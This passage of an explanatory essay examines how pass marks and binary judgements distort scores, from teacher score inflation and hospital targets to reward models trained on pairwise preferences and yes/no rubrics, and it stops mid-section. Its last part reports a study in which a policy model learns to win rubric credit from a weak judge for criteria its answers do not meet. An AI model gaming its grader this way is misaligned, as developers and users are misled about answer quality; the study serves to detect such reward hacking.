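| 10 for passing, with 5 students at each mark below the cutoff | 10 students, by 1 mark on average | 10 marks |
| 0.1 for each mark on a 100-mark scale | 1,000 students, by 0.02 marks each | 20 marks |

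The model assumes that people know the starting score. Students usually don't, so some who are further below the cutoff, or slightly above it, will also work harder to be safe. The model fits markers better because they know the score.

The arithmetic is the same whether a student gains two marks by studying or by pleading with the examiner. A higher pass rate can therefore mean quite different things:

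| | What changes | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Students know more | They also do better on a measure that nobody had a reason to inflate |
| Relabelling | Only the recorded score | The extra passes disappear when someone independent does the marking |
| Shifted effort | Students near the cutoff get help that others might have had | Students far from the cutoff gain less, or fall behind |

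### Bunching

If everyone behaved as in the model, nobody would score one mark below the cutoff and many people would score exactly on it. Real people differ in how much they care about reaching the cutoff and how easily they can raise their score, so scores just below it become less common but don't disappear. Economists call the excess of cases just past a cutoff "bunching". They have used it, for example, to study how taxpayers adjust their incomes around the points where tax rates change.

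To estimate how many students move up to a cutoff, researchers count the students at every score, leave out the scores near the cutoff, and fit a smooth curve through the rest. The curve estimates how many students would have scored near the cutoff if nobody had reacted to it. Suppose the cutoff is 65 and the curve predicts 500 students between 60 and 64. If only 300 students have those scores, and 65 has 200 more students than predicted, then about 200 students, or 40% of those expected to fall just short, have moved up.

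This method shows how many scores moved but not which ones. It also detects only changes that markers make because of the cutoff. A marker who adds two marks to every paper shifts the whole curve and leaves no spike, so a smooth distribution doesn't prove that the marking was honest.

### Teachers who found the missing marks

The strongest evidence on human graders comes from New York's Regents exams, which high school students take in subjects such as English, algebra and history. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues analysed 1.6 million exams taken by New York City students between 2004 and 2010 in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*. Students needed 65 out of 100 on each of five core exams for the standard diploma, though some could earn a lesser diploma with 55. Teachers at the student's own school marked the papers and had to re-mark maths and science papers that scored between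 60 and 64.

Teachers inflated 5.7% of all scores to lift them to one of the two cutoffs. They inflated 43.9% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just below a cutoff.

The students can't have produced this pattern by studying just enough to pass, because only the markers had the charts that convert raw points into a final score. Honest correction of mistakes doesn't explain it either, since that would also lower some scores and wouldn't stop so neatly at the pass mark. The state marked the city's tests for younger pupils centrally, and those scores showed no such jump.

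Both parts of the model are visible in the data. As the 55 cutoff became less important for graduation, teachers inflated fewer scores to reach it. They inflated few scores around 75 and 85, which mattered for some college courses but not for the diploma. Inflation was also somewhat less common in maths and science, where multiple-choice questions counted for more and left less room for judgement. Scores jumped at the cutoffs even on one chemistry exam that was entirely multiple choice, though by less.

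Teachers don't seem to have inflated scores for their own benefit. They inflated 60% of borderline scores in 2001 and 2002, before the main systems for holding schools accountable for results, and 42% from 2008 to 2010, when those systems were in place. In an experiment that paid schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets, the rate was 41% in the schools that could earn the money and 44% in the others. Dee and colleagues think teachers most likely wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. Inflation was also partly a habit of particular groups of teachers. A department's past inflation predicted its later inflation if the staff stayed the same, but hardly at all if they had all changed.

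Teachers did not extend this leniency equally. A school near the bottom of the range inflated 24% of its borderline scores, and one near the top inflated 56%. Teachers were also less likely to help borderline students who had poor behaviour records or who were Black or Hispanic. One could defend the teachers because exam scores contain errors and a student with 64 may well deserve to pass, but lowering the pass mark to 60 would have been just as lenient and would have treated everyone alike.

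### What ended it, and what it did to students

In February 2011, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* reported on the strange distribution of scores. That May, the state told schools to stop re-marking papers that fell just short. It then decided that teachers should no longer mark their own students' exams. The city tried central marking at some schools in 2012, then extended it to all. The table gives the share of borderline scores that teachers raised to 65 in each June's core exams.

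| | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010: old rules | 73% | 62% |
| 2011: no re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012: central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013: central marking everywhere | about 0% | about 0% |

Inflation fell by about 80% when re-marking was banned, though the bad publicity may have caused some of the drop. The evidence for central marking is clearer, because in 2012 inflation disappeared in the trial schools and barely changed elsewhere. Dee and colleagues caution that central marking might not have been enough without the earlier ban. Unlike a student's own teachers, central markers don't know the student and don't work at the student's school, and we can't tell from this result which difference mattered.

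Because the practice ended suddenly, Dee and colleagues could estimate its effects by comparing borderline students with students who scored safely above the cutoff, before and after 2011. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points. It lowered the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, though this estimate fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

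Among students whose borderline scores teachers had raised to a pass, about half would have retaken the exam, passed and graduated anyway. Another 23% wouldn't have graduated in either case. About 17% graduated only because a teacher had raised their score. The remaining 10% or so were harmed, because failing would have made them learn the basics properly and go on to harder courses. Raising a score changed only the label at first, but it had real effects later because students who passed could move on without studying the material again.

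### The four-hour limit in English hospitals

Emergency departments in England have a target of admitting, discharging or transferring patients within four hours. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) found that unusually many patients left the department just before the four hours were up, and used this bunching to study how doctors responded to the target.

Some of this may have been gaming, since a doctor can stop the clock by admitting a patient who could have gone home, and doctors did admit more patients and treat them more intensively. But the affected patients also spent 21 minutes less in the department, and mortality fell by 14%. A death is much harder to relabel than an exam score, so at least part of the improvement was real.

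The lower mortality could have come from the shorter waits or from the extra treatment. In the 2019 version of the paper, Gruber and colleagues argue that the shorter waits were responsible, based on how the effects varied with crowding and the severity of patients' conditions. In a VoxEU column, they report that mortality fell more in groups of patients whose waiting times fell more, but not in groups whose admissions rose more. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't causal, because the groups may differ in other ways.

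The hospital target probably worked better than the Regents pass mark because the easiest way to meet it was closer to its purpose. Hospitals usually had to move the patient to meet the target, whereas a teacher could get a student over the pass mark by changing the score.

The target still gives hospitals no credit for seeing someone after five hours instead of eight, so it could draw staff away from patients who have already waited past the limit. This matters more when many patients wait that long. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, from the economic research institute IFS, reports that hospitals dealt with 79.8% of patients within four hours in December 2019, against a standard of 95%. Ministers were then considering dropping the target, and the IFS urged caution because of the evidence on mortality.

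### Pupils far from the line

Suppose a teacher has ten hours for extra lessons, and each hour raises one pupil's score by one mark. The teacher can spend an hour on each of ten pupils who are one mark short of passing, or all ten hours on one pupil who is ten marks short. The total learning is the same, but the first choice produces ten passes and the second only one.

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, found a similar pattern in Chicago's public schools. The district introduced a test-based accountability system in 1996, and the federal No Child Left Behind law added another in 2002. Under both, it mattered how many pupils reached a set standard. After each reform, reading and maths scores rose among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the least academically advantaged. The 2007 version of the paper reports only mixed evidence of gains among the most advanced.

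The standard was stricter for some school years than for others, and this affected which pupils gained. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the standard determines how teachers divide their time among pupils of different abilities. A lower standard would put passing within reach of weaker pupils, but it would give teachers less reason to help those in the middle.

The pupils in the middle may well have learned more, rather than just being relabelled. The weakest pupils missed out on the gains, though they did not necessarily lose help they used to get. The share of pupils who reach the standard is a poor measure of how a school is doing, because it can rise while the pupils who most need to improve stay where they were.

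### Hiding the cutoff

If people don't know where the cutoff is, they can't aim for it. England tested this with its phonics check, though not in a controlled experiment. Six-year-olds read 40 words, half of them invented, aloud to a teacher they know, who decides which ones they read correctly. In the first years, a pupil needed 32 correct words to pass.

Teachers knew the pass mark in advance in 2012 and 2013. Townley and Gotts (2013), in *Topic Note*, report that in 2012, 7% of pupils scored exactly 32, the pass mark, while just under 2% scored 31. Townley and Gotts estimate that without this spike, the overall pass rate would have fallen from 58% to 54%, based on a smooth curve fitted through the scores, or to 46%, based on predicting borderline pupils' results from characteristics such as sex and family income.

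They consider the 46% more robust, but it is hard to believe. For it to be right, teachers would have had to push many pupils well past the cutoff, because 51% would still have passed even if every pupil with exactly 32 should have failed. The method may be at fault, because it counts a borderline pupil as passing only if the predicted chance of passing is above 50%. A hundred pupils with a 40% chance each would therefore count as a hundred fails, although about 40 of them should pass.

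In 2014 the government didn't announce the pass mark until after the phonics check, and the spike disappeared, according to the Department for Education's *Phonics screening check and national curriculum assessments at key stage 1* (2014). NFER, an educational research organisation, called the secrecy the "most likely explanation" in its evaluation.

The pass rate still rose that year, from 69% to 74%. The share of pupils with full marks rose from 11% to 15%, which teachers can't have caused by nudging pupils over the pass mark of 32. Pupils were probably getting better at the check, and teachers told NFER that they were spending more time on phonics. It is less clear whether pupils were also becoming better readers, because reading and writing results at age seven improved at a similar pace before and after the check began.

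Keeping the pass mark at 32 weakened the secrecy. Freddie Whittaker reported in *Phonics check needs rethink after data shows ‘something dodgy’* that by 2016 the distribution of scores again had a steep rise at 32, though a smaller one than in the first two years. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop told him that teachers "clearly don't like" sorting children into passes and fails. Scores in one later year were still uneven around the officially secret cutoff. The education magazine Tes calculated that a pass mark of 31 would have raised that year's pass rate by less than one percentage point, while a pass mark of 33 would have cut it by more than three.

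Before the 2026 phonics screening check, Tes (2026) told teachers that the pass mark was "not likely to change". The Department for Education's *Phonics screening check attainment* (2026) reports that it changed to 31, the first change since the check began. If many more pupils scored 32 than 31 in 2026, teachers were probably still aiming at the old pass mark of 32.

### Moving or splitting the cutoff

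An exam board could draw the cutoff at random after marking, so that nobody can guess it. If every point between 60 and 70 is equally likely, each extra mark in that range raises the chance of passing by a tenth. If passing is worth 10, each extra mark is then worth 1, and the expected reward rises steadily across the range. In the model, with k still at 5, students in the range raise their scores by a fifth of a mark instead of up to two marks.

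But the total gain doesn't fall. If there are 50 students at each mark, 500 students each gain a fifth of a mark, which comes to 100 marks, the same as with a single fixed cutoff. Four cutoffs worth 2.5 each also produce a total of 100, with students moving by up to one mark. So does a reward of 1 for each mark between 60 and 70.

Spreading the reward in these ways makes individual scores more accurate, because no one's score is far from what it should be. It reduces the total amount of gaming only if it moves some of the reward to a part of the scale with fewer people. The only other ways to reduce the total are to make crossing less valuable or to make scores harder to change. Central marking makes scores harder to change, which fits its success in New York. Such measures can also hurt some of the people whom gaming had helped. Dee and colleagues cite a Romanian study in which cameras in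 exam rooms reduced cheating but also reduced poor students' access to college.

A random cutoff would also give some students good grounds to complain, because a student with 66 might pass one year and fail the next only because of the draw.

Several researchers want to reward schools on a graded scale instead of by pass rates. When the British government said it wanted 90% of pupils to pass the phonics check, FFT Education Datalab warned that this would draw attention to borderline pupils, and suggested aiming for a higher average score. C-SAIL, an American research centre, proposes an index that has as many performance levels as possible and gives more weight to pupils' progress than to the level they reach. These proposals are sensible, but they are based on the problems with cutoffs rather than on trials of the alternatives.

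When a school is judged by its average mark, a mark gained by the weakest pupil counts as much as one gained by a borderline pupil, so teachers no longer have a reason to ignore pupils far from the cutoff. But teachers who mark their own pupils can then raise the school's result by being generous to any of them. Generosity spread across all the papers would not leave a detectable spike in the marks, so independent marking would matter even more.

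## Reward models trained on which of two answers is better

Chatbot developers typically collect human judgments for their reward models by asking which of two answers is better. This format has no pass mark that a rater could nudge an answer over, as a teacher might when grading an essay. But it still binarizes a graded judgment, namely how much better one answer is than the other, with the cutoff at a difference of zero.

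### From choices to scores

Most of these reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described in 1952. It gives every answer a reward, r, and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If the two rewards are equal, raters choose A half the time. They choose A 73% of the time if its reward is 1 higher, and 95% of the time if it is 3 higher. This is the same curve as in item response theory, with the other answer's reward as the cutoff.

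The reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and produces r. Write d for the reward of the answer the rater chose minus the reward of the one the rater rejected. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total of

−log σ(d)

over all the labelled pairs. This loss is 3.05 if the model scores the rejected answer 3 higher, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 0.05 if it scores the chosen answer 3 higher. If a share p of raters prefer A, the loss for that pair is lowest when r_A − r_B = ln(p/(1 − p)). A 75% majority therefore gives a gap of 1.1, and a 95% majority a gap of 2.9.

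### Where the strength of a preference goes

A rater who finds answer A slightly better than answer B gives the same label as one who finds it far better. The model can recover the strength of a preference only from how often raters disagree or make mistakes, which assumes they do so more often when two answers are close.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes raters who chose the better of two answers and then said how much better it was. The raters agreed with one another more when the difference was large. Meta's reward model for helpfulness picked the same answer as the rater on 81% of pairs where the rater called the chosen answer "significantly better", but on only 55% of pairs where the rater called it "negligibly better" or was unsure.

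The assumption fails when a difference is small but obvious. Suppose two answers are identical except that one has a spelling mistake. Everyone prefers the one without the mistake, though hardly anyone cares much. In another pair, one answer gives sound medical advice and the other recommends a fatal dose. Everyone prefers the sound advice, so both pairs get the same labels.

When raters always agree, no finite gap in reward minimises the loss, which falls from 0.05 at a gap of 3 to 0.00005 at a gap of 10 and keeps falling as the gap grows. The model's final gap depends on when the developers stop training, whether they penalise large rewards, and what the network has learned from other pairs. The labels for these two pairs don't help the model tell the typo from the overdose.

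### Raters who want different things

Disagreement can also mean that people have different needs. Suppose 60% of users gain 1 unit from answer A compared with answer B, and 40% lose 5 units. On average, A is worse by 1.4 units (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5). But if every user picks the answer that suits them, 60% of the labels favour A, and the model learns that A is better by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the minority lost only half a unit, A would be better on average but the labels would be the same, so no training method can distinguish the two populations using only the labels.

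The result changes if people choose less consistently. If each user follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own gains and losses, the majority, who care only a little, pick A 73% of the time and the minority almost never do. A then gets 44% of the labels and loses. If users are twice as sensitive to differences, A gets 53% and wins again. Random error in the choices can therefore improve the result, because a majority with weak preferences counts for less when its members sometimes pick the answer they like less.

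*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the service for most users but badly harms those who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the user's income "hidden context" because it affects the labels but isn't among the reward model's inputs.

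### The voting rule inside the loss

With more than two answers, the reward model has to fit all the comparisons onto one scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it then ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the key equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and gives a short proof. At the lowest loss, the average share of raters who prefer an answer must equal the average share the model predicts. That prediction rises with the answer's reward, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward.

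An answer can beat every other one head to head and still not have the highest Borda count. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but with two points for each first place and one for each second, B scores 140 and A scores 120.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
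| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both rivals, but B gets the highest reward. This may be a good outcome, since B is everybody's first or second choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and that critics think this rewards blandness.

The influence of C, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. Without C, A would come out ahead. If the data contained two versions of C in slightly different words, B's count would rise to 80%. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the reward can depend on which answers happened to be in the sample. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but it requires a definition of "close".

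Developers may also change the voting rule without meaning to. Many collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that the model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, which in this example puts A first. The 60 raters who prefer A could also make it win by falsely claiming that C was better than B, which would drop B's count to 40%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) cites the Borda result as a case in which designers adopt a voting rule while intending to stay neutral.

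The theorem assumes unlimited, evenly sampled comparisons and a model that can give each answer any reward. But real networks must score all answers with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a linear reward model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda count ranks answers in the same order as the average benefit to users if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, as with ordinary random error. This condition fails in the Pell Grant example because opinions about the grant vary much more than opinions about most other content.

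### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to produce a range of scores for each answer. In one version, it outputs an average, μ, and a spread, s. When a rater prefers A to B, the loss is

−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. A wide spread warns developers that something they haven't recorded affects people's opinions of that answer.

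They tested this on comparisons from Anthropic in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The data given to the reward models didn't show which instruction a rater had followed. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

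| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on all comparisons | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Range of scores, using a very low score from the range | 20.3% | 66.4% |

Another version, which gives a probability to each of several possible scores, lowered the first figure to 13.4%. The improvement came from scoring answers cautiously, since both versions did worse than the standard model when the researchers used the average score. Cautious scoring suits a conflict between helpfulness and harm, but it could make the Pell Grant problem worse, because information that most users find slightly annoying would also get a low score. The method still learns only from choices, so it can't distinguish a minority's loss of 5 units from a loss of half a unit.

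In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much benefit users can lose because of this missing information. They divide the best average benefit that any policy could give users by the average benefit that the trained policy gives, and look for the population with the highest ratio. Benefits range from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. If each person compares only one pair of answers, every training method has some population for which the ratio is at least about β/2. When β is 10, people choose an answer that is better by 0.1 about 73% of the time, and the population with the highest ratio gets at most about a fifth of the best possible average benefit.

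For large β, the worst case for ordinary reward-model training is at least twice as bad as this limit. It can be far worse when developers also keep the policy close to the original model, as is standard. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. Instead of using reward scores, it looks for a policy whose answers people prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. These results are worst cases, so they don't measure how much a typical group of users loses.

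Asking each person for a second comparison could help. With one comparison per person, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. With two related comparisons, an indifferent person's answers would be unrelated, while a person with strong views would side with the same camp both times. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that two comparisons per person can be enough under certain assumptions. They also describe studies that infer the strength of a preference from how long people take to choose.

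### Four ways to keep the strength

Developers can also ask raters how much better the chosen answer is and use that rating in the loss. In *Llama 2*, Meta subtracted a margin from the difference between the two answers' scores. In one version, the margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A significantly better answer must therefore score 3 points above the rejected answer to get the same loss as a negligibly better answer that scores the same as the rejected one.

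Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiply the loss by the strength of the preference instead. A "much better" label counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one, as if the same pair appeared three times in the data.

Soft labels replace the rater's choice with a probability. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 0.95 for the strongest level of preference and 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for the weaker ones. Soft labels keep the gap between the two answers' rewards finite even when raters are unanimous. If everyone calls A slightly better, the best gap is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.1, and if everyone calls it significantly better, the best gap is 2.9. The margin and scaled losses push the gap up without limit in both cases.

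Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers have to guess all these numbers. Their own method, ordinal regression, learns cutoffs between the levels at the same time as the rewards. It works like Samejima's graded response model, with the gap between two answers in place of a person's latent score. The probability of a given level is

σ(u − d) − σ(l − d),

where l and u are the cutoffs below and above that level. In its best-performing version, the cutoffs for preferring one answer mirror those for preferring the other. The method can also run away, because if the model fits every label, doubling all the rewards and cutoffs lowers the loss further. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by penalising large cutoffs.

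The last column shows the gap that minimises each loss for the earlier pair of answers, where 60 users gain a little from A and 40 lose a lot. This assumes that the 60 say A is slightly better and the 40 give B the strongest rating.

| Method | Loss for one label | Best r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | −log σ(d) | 0.41 |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | −log σ(d − m) | 0.40 |
| Scaled by 1 or 3 | −m log σ(d) | −0.69 |
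| Soft label of 0.75 or 0.95 | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | −0.12 |
| Ordinal, with cutoffs at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on each side of zero | −log(σ(u − d) − σ(l − d)) | −0.51 |

All the methods except the margin now score B higher, in line with the average user's preference. The margin fails here because it sets only a minimum gap between the scores, so nothing keeps the gap small when the preference is slight. The ordinal loss treats the strongest level exactly as a margin of 3 does, but for the weaker levels it also penalises gaps that are too large.

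Developers lose this benefit if they remove disagreements before training. Wang and colleagues collected three to five opinions on each pair and kept the three most similar. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This filtering makes the labels more reliable if disagreement is mostly error, but it also discards the opinions of a minority with a strong and genuine objection.

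### What "slightly better" could mean

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) provide a theory for soft labels in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They treat a label as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer answer A, and they suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would choose that answer. Individual raters can be wrong, as long as the labels for each pair average to the true share.

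Under this assumption, coarse and fine labels lead to the same reward model with unlimited data. With limited data, finer labels help because they are less noisy. Suppose 80% of raters choose A over B. Scoring A as 1 and B as 0 gives an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16. If raters can also answer "equal", scored as 0.5, then 60% might choose A and 40% "equal". The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, finer labels produced more accurate reward models, and including some ties also helped.

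The theory defines strength as a forecast of how many people agree, not how much they care. A rater who followed the guideline would rate the preference for the version without the spelling mistake as strongest, because nearly everyone shares it. The 60 and the 40 would all be trying to estimate the same 60%, so their ratings would again fail to show how much the minority loses.

### How much the extra information helps

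The gains so far are modest. In *Llama 2*, Meta's margin raised the helpfulness model's accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%. The larger margin gave 62.9%, with slightly higher accuracy on clear differences and slightly lower accuracy on the closest ones. It also pushed the reward scores towards two extremes, even though the method was meant to preserve degree. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta still asked raters for four levels of strength but merged the top two and discarded the rest.

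Estimating the strength of a preference instead of asking for it has had mixed results. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports only minor gains from using a margin alone on pairs with strong preferences, but better results from combining the margin with soft labels.

Wang and colleagues compared three losses on the same human data. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, the plain Bradley-Terry loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5%, while the scaled loss scored 92.7%. They also used each loss to train a chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a test of chatbot answers, the chatbots scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 respectively, with a margin of error of nearly three points. The scaled loss's better use of preference strength therefore made no detectable difference to the chatbots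 on that test.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on two data sets and tested them on two benchmarks. In seven of the twelve resulting comparisons, the mirrored ordinal method beat the best of the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. Its results ranged from 3.9 points worse to 4.1 points better, with an average gain of only 0.2 points. This is a severe test of the ordinal method, because a developer doesn't know beforehand which simpler method will do best. Averaged over all twelve, the ordinal method scored 71.1%, against 69.4% for scaled, 69.1% for margin and 66.8% for soft labels. But the experiments used a single random seed, so some of these differences may be luck.

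The ordinal method learns something about how strong a preference is. On HelpSteer3 validation data, it predicted the rater's exact level on a seven-level scale about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. On HelpSteer2 test data, these figures were 30% and 73%. The simpler methods came within one level on 37% to 49% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, after the researchers had fitted cutoffs to the methods' scores. Judging by the distribution that Wang and colleagues report, always guessing "equal" would come within one level about 55% of the time, which is well below the ordinal method's rate but above those of the simpler methods.

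Afsharrad and colleagues also found that their method made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for plain Bradley-Terry, and that its average error was 87% smaller in reward points. The drop in the number of errors is easier to interpret than the drop in their size, because the penalty on large cutoffs keeps all the ordinal model's rewards small. Its errors would be smaller in points even if they were just as large relative to its other scores.

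In another test, they randomly moved every training label up or down by one level. The RewardBench score barely changed, from 84.3% to 84.6%. They take this as a sign that the method tolerates noisy labels. It also suggests that RewardBench is a poor measure of preference strength, because it checks only which answer is preferred, and moving a label by one level never reverses that preference.

### The case for plain comparisons

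Lambert describes reducing graded preferences to "chosen" and "rejected" as the most common practice, and there are good reasons for it, including that choosing is quick. Meta used comparisons mainly so that its raters could cover a wider variety of prompts, and its reward models were still improving as it collected more data. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, add that large collections of such choices already exist, while more detailed annotation is expensive and makes those collections harder to reuse.

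Comparisons also don't require raters' scales to match, and they can pick up differences that ratings miss. In Wang and colleagues' data, 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still showed a consistent preference for one answer.

Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer brings back the problem of mismatched scales. Under the scaled loss, a rater who says "much better" freely has three times the influence of one who rarely goes beyond "slightly better". Agreement on direction and strength together was only moderate in the raw HelpSteer2 data, at 0.49 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids this problem by using data on which of two preferences is stronger. The reward gap for the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one, so raters don't have to agree on what "much better" means.

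None of this is a strong reason to avoid recording how much raters prefer one answer to the other. They have already read both answers by the time they choose, so asking this probably adds little work, and developers can ignore the responses if they prove unreliable.

A comparison also can't show whether either answer is good, however carefully raters grade the difference. In Meta's safety data, both answers were unsafe in 35% of pairs. The less dangerous one still counted as "chosen", just like a safe answer that beat an unsafe one. Meta therefore collected a separate label for whether each answer was safe. When it trained the safety model on that label as well, the model caught 90% of unsafe answers, up from 73%.

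## Yes/no rubrics as training rewards

A rubric avoids one weakness of comparisons. Because the judge marks every answer against written criteria, two bad answers can both get a low score. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where s is the judge's mark for a criterion, 1 or 0, and w is its weight. Some rubrics also list things to avoid. Developers either subtract points when an answer does one of these things or add points when it doesn't.

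Gunjal and colleagues give a rubric for a question about a 65-kilogram patient whose blood has become dangerously acidic. A standard formula says that 780 units of sodium bicarbonate would correct the problem, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting it too fast is risky. These are the criteria, with the weights used in training:

| Criterion | Weight |
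|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 |
| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 |
| Interprets the blood test | 0.3 |

A short answer that recommends the right dose, explains why it is partial and warns about the risk earns 2.6 out of 5.3 points, or 0.49. A long answer that does everything except recommend the right dose scores 0.81, but it is less useful to a doctor who needs to know how much to give.

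### Marking the list or grading the whole

Gunjal and colleagues compared this weighted sum with a single mark from 1 to 10, which the judge gave after reading the same list. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. A judge marks each reply on the criteria for its conversation, and the score is the points earned, minus any penalties, divided by the maximum. HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which physicians agreed on, for common situations such as emergencies.

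Training on the single mark did best overall. Compared with training on a 1–10 mark from a judge without a rubric, it raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7%. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more reassuring, because HealthBench is itself a yes/no rubric and a model can do well on it partly by learning what rubrics tend to contain.

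Which criteria were on the list seems to have mattered more than their weights. In one comparison, Gunjal and colleagues got a HealthBench score of 37.2% with the full rubric and 38.8% after removing the labels that marked each criterion's importance for the judge. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

Those experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, as the judge in both training and the HealthBench test. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what a model learns from such a judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

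Every 25 training steps, a reference panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers on the same criteria. The panel's marks had no effect on training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical marks and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

The exploitation rate measures reward hacking. It is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credited it at one check but not at the check before. If an answer gains four criteria of equal weight and all three panel models reject one of them, the rate is 25%.

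| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed at 19–28% |

These figures are conservative, since a credit can stand when only one of the three panel models accepts it. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 percentage points.

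The rate can rise without the model learning to fool the judge, because when real improvements run out, mistakes make up more of the new credits even if the judge makes no more of them than before. But the HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 judged, also suggest that training with the weak judge had started to do harm. The score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, although that judge's marks kept improving. The final score was still higher than at the start, but lower than the 31.6% the model ended at with the strong judge.

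Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit, grouping them by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. For example, the judge might give credit for fever alone when the criterion required both fever and a stiff neck as warning signs. In 35%, the judge credited a claim that the answer only implied, or one that lacked the reason or qualification the criterion asked for. In 29%, it credited something related to what the criterion asked for but not the same. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

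Every judge had instructions to answer no unless the whole criterion was met. Under this rule, a model gets no reward for meeting half of a criterion. But if a judge rounds up to yes, the model gets no further reward for adding the missing part. Partial credit might help with both problems, but this study didn't test it.

### What the list leaves out

A stronger judge didn't solve everything. After training with GPT-OSS-120B, panel models that had the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. The panel's ratings without the rubric show what had changed:

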